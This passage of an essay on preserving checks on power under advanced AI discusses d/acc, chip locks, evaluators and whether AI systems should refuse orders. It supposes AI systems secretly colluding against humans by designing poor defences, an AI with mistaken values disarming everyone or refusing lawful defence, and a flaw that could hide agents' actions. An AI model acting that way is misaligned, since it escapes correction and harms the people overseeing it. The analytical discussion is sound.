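The researchers also used the fact that countries tend to democratise in regional waves, as in Eastern Europe after 1989. A neighbour's revolution can bring democracy to a country for reasons that have little to do with its own economy. This method gave similar results. But in *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* (2016), Ruiz Pozuelo, Slipowitz and Vuletin had found no effect on growth after excluding transitions that economic turmoil had helped to cause. They identified these by asking 165 experts why particular countries had become democratic. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that democracy does serious harm to growth, but leave the size of the benefit uncertain.

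We can't assume that democracy's economic benefits would continue under advanced AI. Acemoglu and colleagues found signs that democracies grew faster partly because they invested more in schooling and had less unrest. A government that needed neither educated workers nor peaceful citizens might lose little income by abandoning democracy.

### When one actor can ruin everyone

Dividing power leaves more people able to do something terrible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless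 the world leaves its present, partly anarchic condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can settle every conflict between states, and at least a few people would use a destructive technology.

Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, thinks something like it probably is. He asks whether anyone will discover "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. But scientists accidentally made mousepox much deadlier, and few people before the twentieth century could have guessed that bringing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city.

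If such recipes exist, a government might have to watch everyone. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which each person wears a "freedom tag" that uploads sound and video for machines to interpret. This would protect people from lone attackers but expose them to whoever ran the system.

Destructive people aren't the only danger. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the unilateralist's curse (2016), which can affect people who all mean well. Suppose twenty laboratories could each release a dangerous virus design, and each honestly considers whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The laboratory that most underestimates the risk decides for everyone. If each has an independent 5% chance of making a ruinous release, the chance that at least one does is

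1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Requiring consent would help, but too many vetoes would create another problem. In this table, each of the twenty has a 5% chance of supporting a ruinous act and a 95% chance of supporting a good one.

| Consents needed | Ruinous act goes ahead | Good act fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | practically never |
| 2 | 26% | practically never |
| 3 | 7.5% | practically never |
| 11 | under 1 in a billion | about 1 in 90 million |
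| 20 | practically never | 64% |

Majority rule does very well here if the twenty decide independently. Unanimity blocks most good measures. The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth had roughly this problem, because a single member of its parliament could end a session and cancel the laws it had passed. This often paralysed the state in the eighteenth century, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided up its territory.

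The table also shows why a recipe for ruin is so dangerous. A majority vote can stop a laboratory only if the laboratory needs others' permission to act.

Competition adds to the risk. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams that can build AI sooner by skimping on safety. In their model, more teams or more knowledge of rivals' progress can make a disaster more likely. Pluralism therefore benefits people most when power is hard to use for destruction and rivals can agree on limits.

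### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, hopes to avoid both catastrophe and central control by changing which technologies arrive first. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he reports asking people on three online platforms whether they would rather let someone monopolise a dangerous technology or delay it by ten years. An overwhelming majority preferred delay, whoever would hold the monopoly.

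Vitalik Buterin proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack and don't hand more power to a central authority. *d/acc* (2025), his update, connects these two aims by arguing that small groups can live as they like when defence is easy, but when attack is easy, people fight until the strongest rules them or accept a protector who then stays in charge.

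He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which air filters have already slowed the virus and pocket testers warn people when it is in the room. About 60% of people put on masks when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. This brings the number of people each patient infects below one, so the outbreak dies out without a government lockdown.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that his plan might work if strong AI were fifty years away, but it might arrive within a few years, before the defences are ready. He therefore proposes making people legally liable for harm their AI does, and making equipment owners liable for harm done by an AI that hacks and uses their equipment. If stronger measures proved necessary, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. He admits that armies would probably be exempt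 from ordinary safety rules, and he considers them the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

The plan also needs defence to beat attack in every important domain. Buterin wants protection against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation. If defence had an independent 90% chance of winning in each, it would have a 66% chance of winning in all four. Nuclear weapons already favour attack, and deterrence rather than defence has kept countries from using them. Nielsen thinks there may also be "dominant" recipes for ruin that no defensive technology could stop, such as an easily made self-replicating machine. The only protection would then be to keep people from discovering or using the recipe. Buterin's approach is still very valuable because it makes such controls necessary less often.

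Another objection concerns the scenario Buterin responds to in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), in which superhuman AI leads to near-utopia or annihilation by 2030. If the best AI systems were secretly cooperating against humans, they could design poor defences or none at all. Defensive acceleration therefore assumes that some capable AI systems remain on the defenders' side.

A balance between rivals can also break down if AI improves fast enough, a danger Buterin discussed with 80,000 Hours. If two companies' capabilities double every year, a company that is one year ahead stays twice as capable as its rival. But suppose the growth rate itself keeps rising, so that capability is 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of years left before some technical limit. A company with a one-year lead is then 1.1 times as capable as its rival ten years before the limit, twice as capable one year before it,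 and thirteen times as capable one month before it. A check that depends on rivals being roughly equal could fail within months.

### Evaluators, access and shared projects

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. This requires being able to change the goals, notice what is happening, decide what to do and intervene with enough force. The people and systems doing the work also need compatible aims. A proposed check can fail on any of these requirements, so they are a useful way to test it.

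Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company, mainly help detect problems. They could look for secret loyalties in a model or learn that executives had reserved the best systems for themselves. Such access can produce real evidence. The outsiders who reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 found a flaw that could have hidden agents' actions. But an evaluator whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss lacks the independence Madison wanted. Independent funding and a right to publish findings would help. Even then, someone else would have to stop the company, and recent voluntary commitments give little assurance that it would stop itself.

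Wider access to powerful AI would reduce the danger that a few people could outplan everyone else. A legislature could check a president's claims more effectively if its AI were as good as the president's. Competition may help spread access. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* that a company far ahead of its rivals would be tempted to keep its best models to itself and use them to train better ones, while two evenly matched companies would each gain customers by releasing theirs.

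However, giving everyone every capability could spread instructions for causing catastrophes. A compromise would let courts, opposition parties and journalists use the strongest systems for law, analysis and defence, but block help with making pathogens or attacking computers. Setting these limits would be hard, since an AI that finds a software flaw can help someone fix or exploit it. Whoever set them could also hamper opponents in the name of safety, so the limits would need review.

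In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a broader scheme that treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies. Each actor can have economic, physical or legal power, as well as power over information and how people interpret it. They want to stop any actor from dominating the rest. Some of their proposals spread power out, such as local vetoes over the use of AI, competing public and private models, and time limits on any authority given to AI. Others need a central authority, such as bans on letting AI decide criminal sentences or asylum claims, and oversight bodies that can demand documents.

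The scheme from Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues usefully draws attention to who can check whom. But its list of people's checks includes votes, protests, civil disobedience and juries that refuse to convict, which act on the state, and strikes and boycotts, which act on companies. Several of these depend on leverage that advanced AI might remove. The scheme also lists misinformation and price manipulation among AI's checks on others, though these harm people rather than protect them. And an AI that always obeys a president is part of the president's power, so counting it as a separate actor would make power look more divided than it is. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit the scheme to liberal democracies with market economies, and warn that it could produce many committees and few decisions.

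Countries could also build the most advanced AI together, so that none could use it alone. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. A joint AI project could face a similar dispute over when the leading country must give up its advantage. It would also put an unusually powerful system in one place, where a faction that took over the project could use it against everyone else.

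Buterin proposes a way for countries to share control of AI without sharing a laboratory. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that lets them keep running only if three international bodies sign an authorisation every week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. A signature would work for every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country's computers and leave another's running.

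Requiring unanimous approval protects better against capture but makes deadlock much more likely. Suppose each of the three bodies has an independent 1% chance each week of refusing to sign without good reason, perhaps because of a political quarrel. If all three must sign, there is a 79% chance of at least one needless shutdown within a year. If any two are enough, the chance falls to about 1.5%, but two corrupt bodies could then keep dangerous systems running over the third's objection.

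### AI systems that refuse

Automation would remove the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help with a coup, but AI systems could refuse in their place. Barak, who was working at OpenAI when he wrote his essay, argues for obedient AI but takes the loss of this human check seriously. He wants systems that follow the intent of their instructions and honestly report what they have done. He thinks researchers can make such systems increasingly reliable, and that the systems don't need an inherent love of humanity.

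But Barak concedes that disobedience has been essential to protecting humanity. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged his instruments' warning of an American missile attack to be false. Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Barak doubts that any government would willingly use an AI that behaved as they did. He suggests keeping people in charge of high-stakes decisions, giving the public access to the instructions and messages of government AIs, and making those AIs put the constitution and other laws above the orders they receive.

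That last suggestion brings the two sides closer together. An AI that puts the law above the president's orders will refuse an unlawful order, even if it has no values of its own. The two sides still disagree about what it should do when the law is unclear, or when a leader has taken over the courts that interpret it.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally required. Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks it to. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts and elections can still hold the powerful to account, and whether the powerful are acting openly. Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine human oversight and, for now, to rule out reporting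 wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not some specialised ones.

The late 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that build on the model, then those of users. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue goals of their own, such as preserving themselves or enforcing morality. It also forbids them to help with persecution, mass surveillance or eroding people's participation in civic life. Both companies therefore want models that refuse some orders but don't enforce morality on their own initiative.

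The difference between an AI with values of its own and one that mainly follows rules would matter most in a case nobody had foreseen. If a president postponed an election by a month, then by a year, and a compliant court approved each step, the first AI might recognise a seizure of power and stop helping, while the second might continue because each order was lawful. But the first AI could also wrongly refuse to help during a real emergency, or believe a forged message accusing a lawful government of a coup.

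Mistakes in an AI's values could be worse than mistakes in its orders, because people might be unable to correct them. A system that learned to hate violence could refuse to defend a country under attack, and a more powerful one might disarm everybody. Madison's objection to an independent monarch also applies, since an authority that doesn't depend on society may not protect it. Nielsen's objection to pure obedience is just as serious, since a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage in the hands of a doomsday cult. Allowing an AI to refuse orders but do nothing further seems a reasonable middle course, because people have more chance to correct a mistake if the AI merely stops working than if it acts to prevent what it disapproves of.

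Copies of an AI are also a weaker check than a crowd of people. If a coup needs 1,000 soldiers, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 23,000. If it needs 1,000 copies of one AI, which all make the same choice, and that AI has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that none refuses is 99%. The real difference is smaller, because soldiers influence each other. Designers could make the AI almost certain to refuse, which no army can do with soldiers. But a plotter could keep rewording the request, or retrain the model if he controlled it. Refusal is a dependable check only if no single person can alter the system and outsiders can confirm that nobody has.

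### What still works without human cooperation

Without leverage, people could still restrain rulers and companies through votes and court rulings, but only if the machines that enforced the law obeyed it rather than the leader. Evaluators could still discover wrongdoing, but publishing their findings would have little effect unless readers could act on them.

Rival states with their own AI and armed forces are the check most likely to survive, because neither state needs its citizens' cooperation to resist the other. They are also the most likely to race each other. And their rivalry may do nothing to protect the people inside each state, since two dictatorships can deter each other for centuries while both oppress their citizens.

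Within a country, the surviving checks would have to control something the ruler's machines need. Separate bodies could each hold a key to the chips, and changing AI soldiers' instructions could require the consent of the legislature, the courts and the executive. This resembles Madison's plan, but it divides control of machines as well as offices. The keyholders would have to be hard to replace, bribe or threaten, and the system would fail if the ruler could build chips without the lock. Nobody has yet shown that such a system would hold against a determined government.

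A legislature can still refuse to fund an automated army until lawmakers have their own key to it. Once the army exists and obeys only its commander, they would have to ask the commander for a key.
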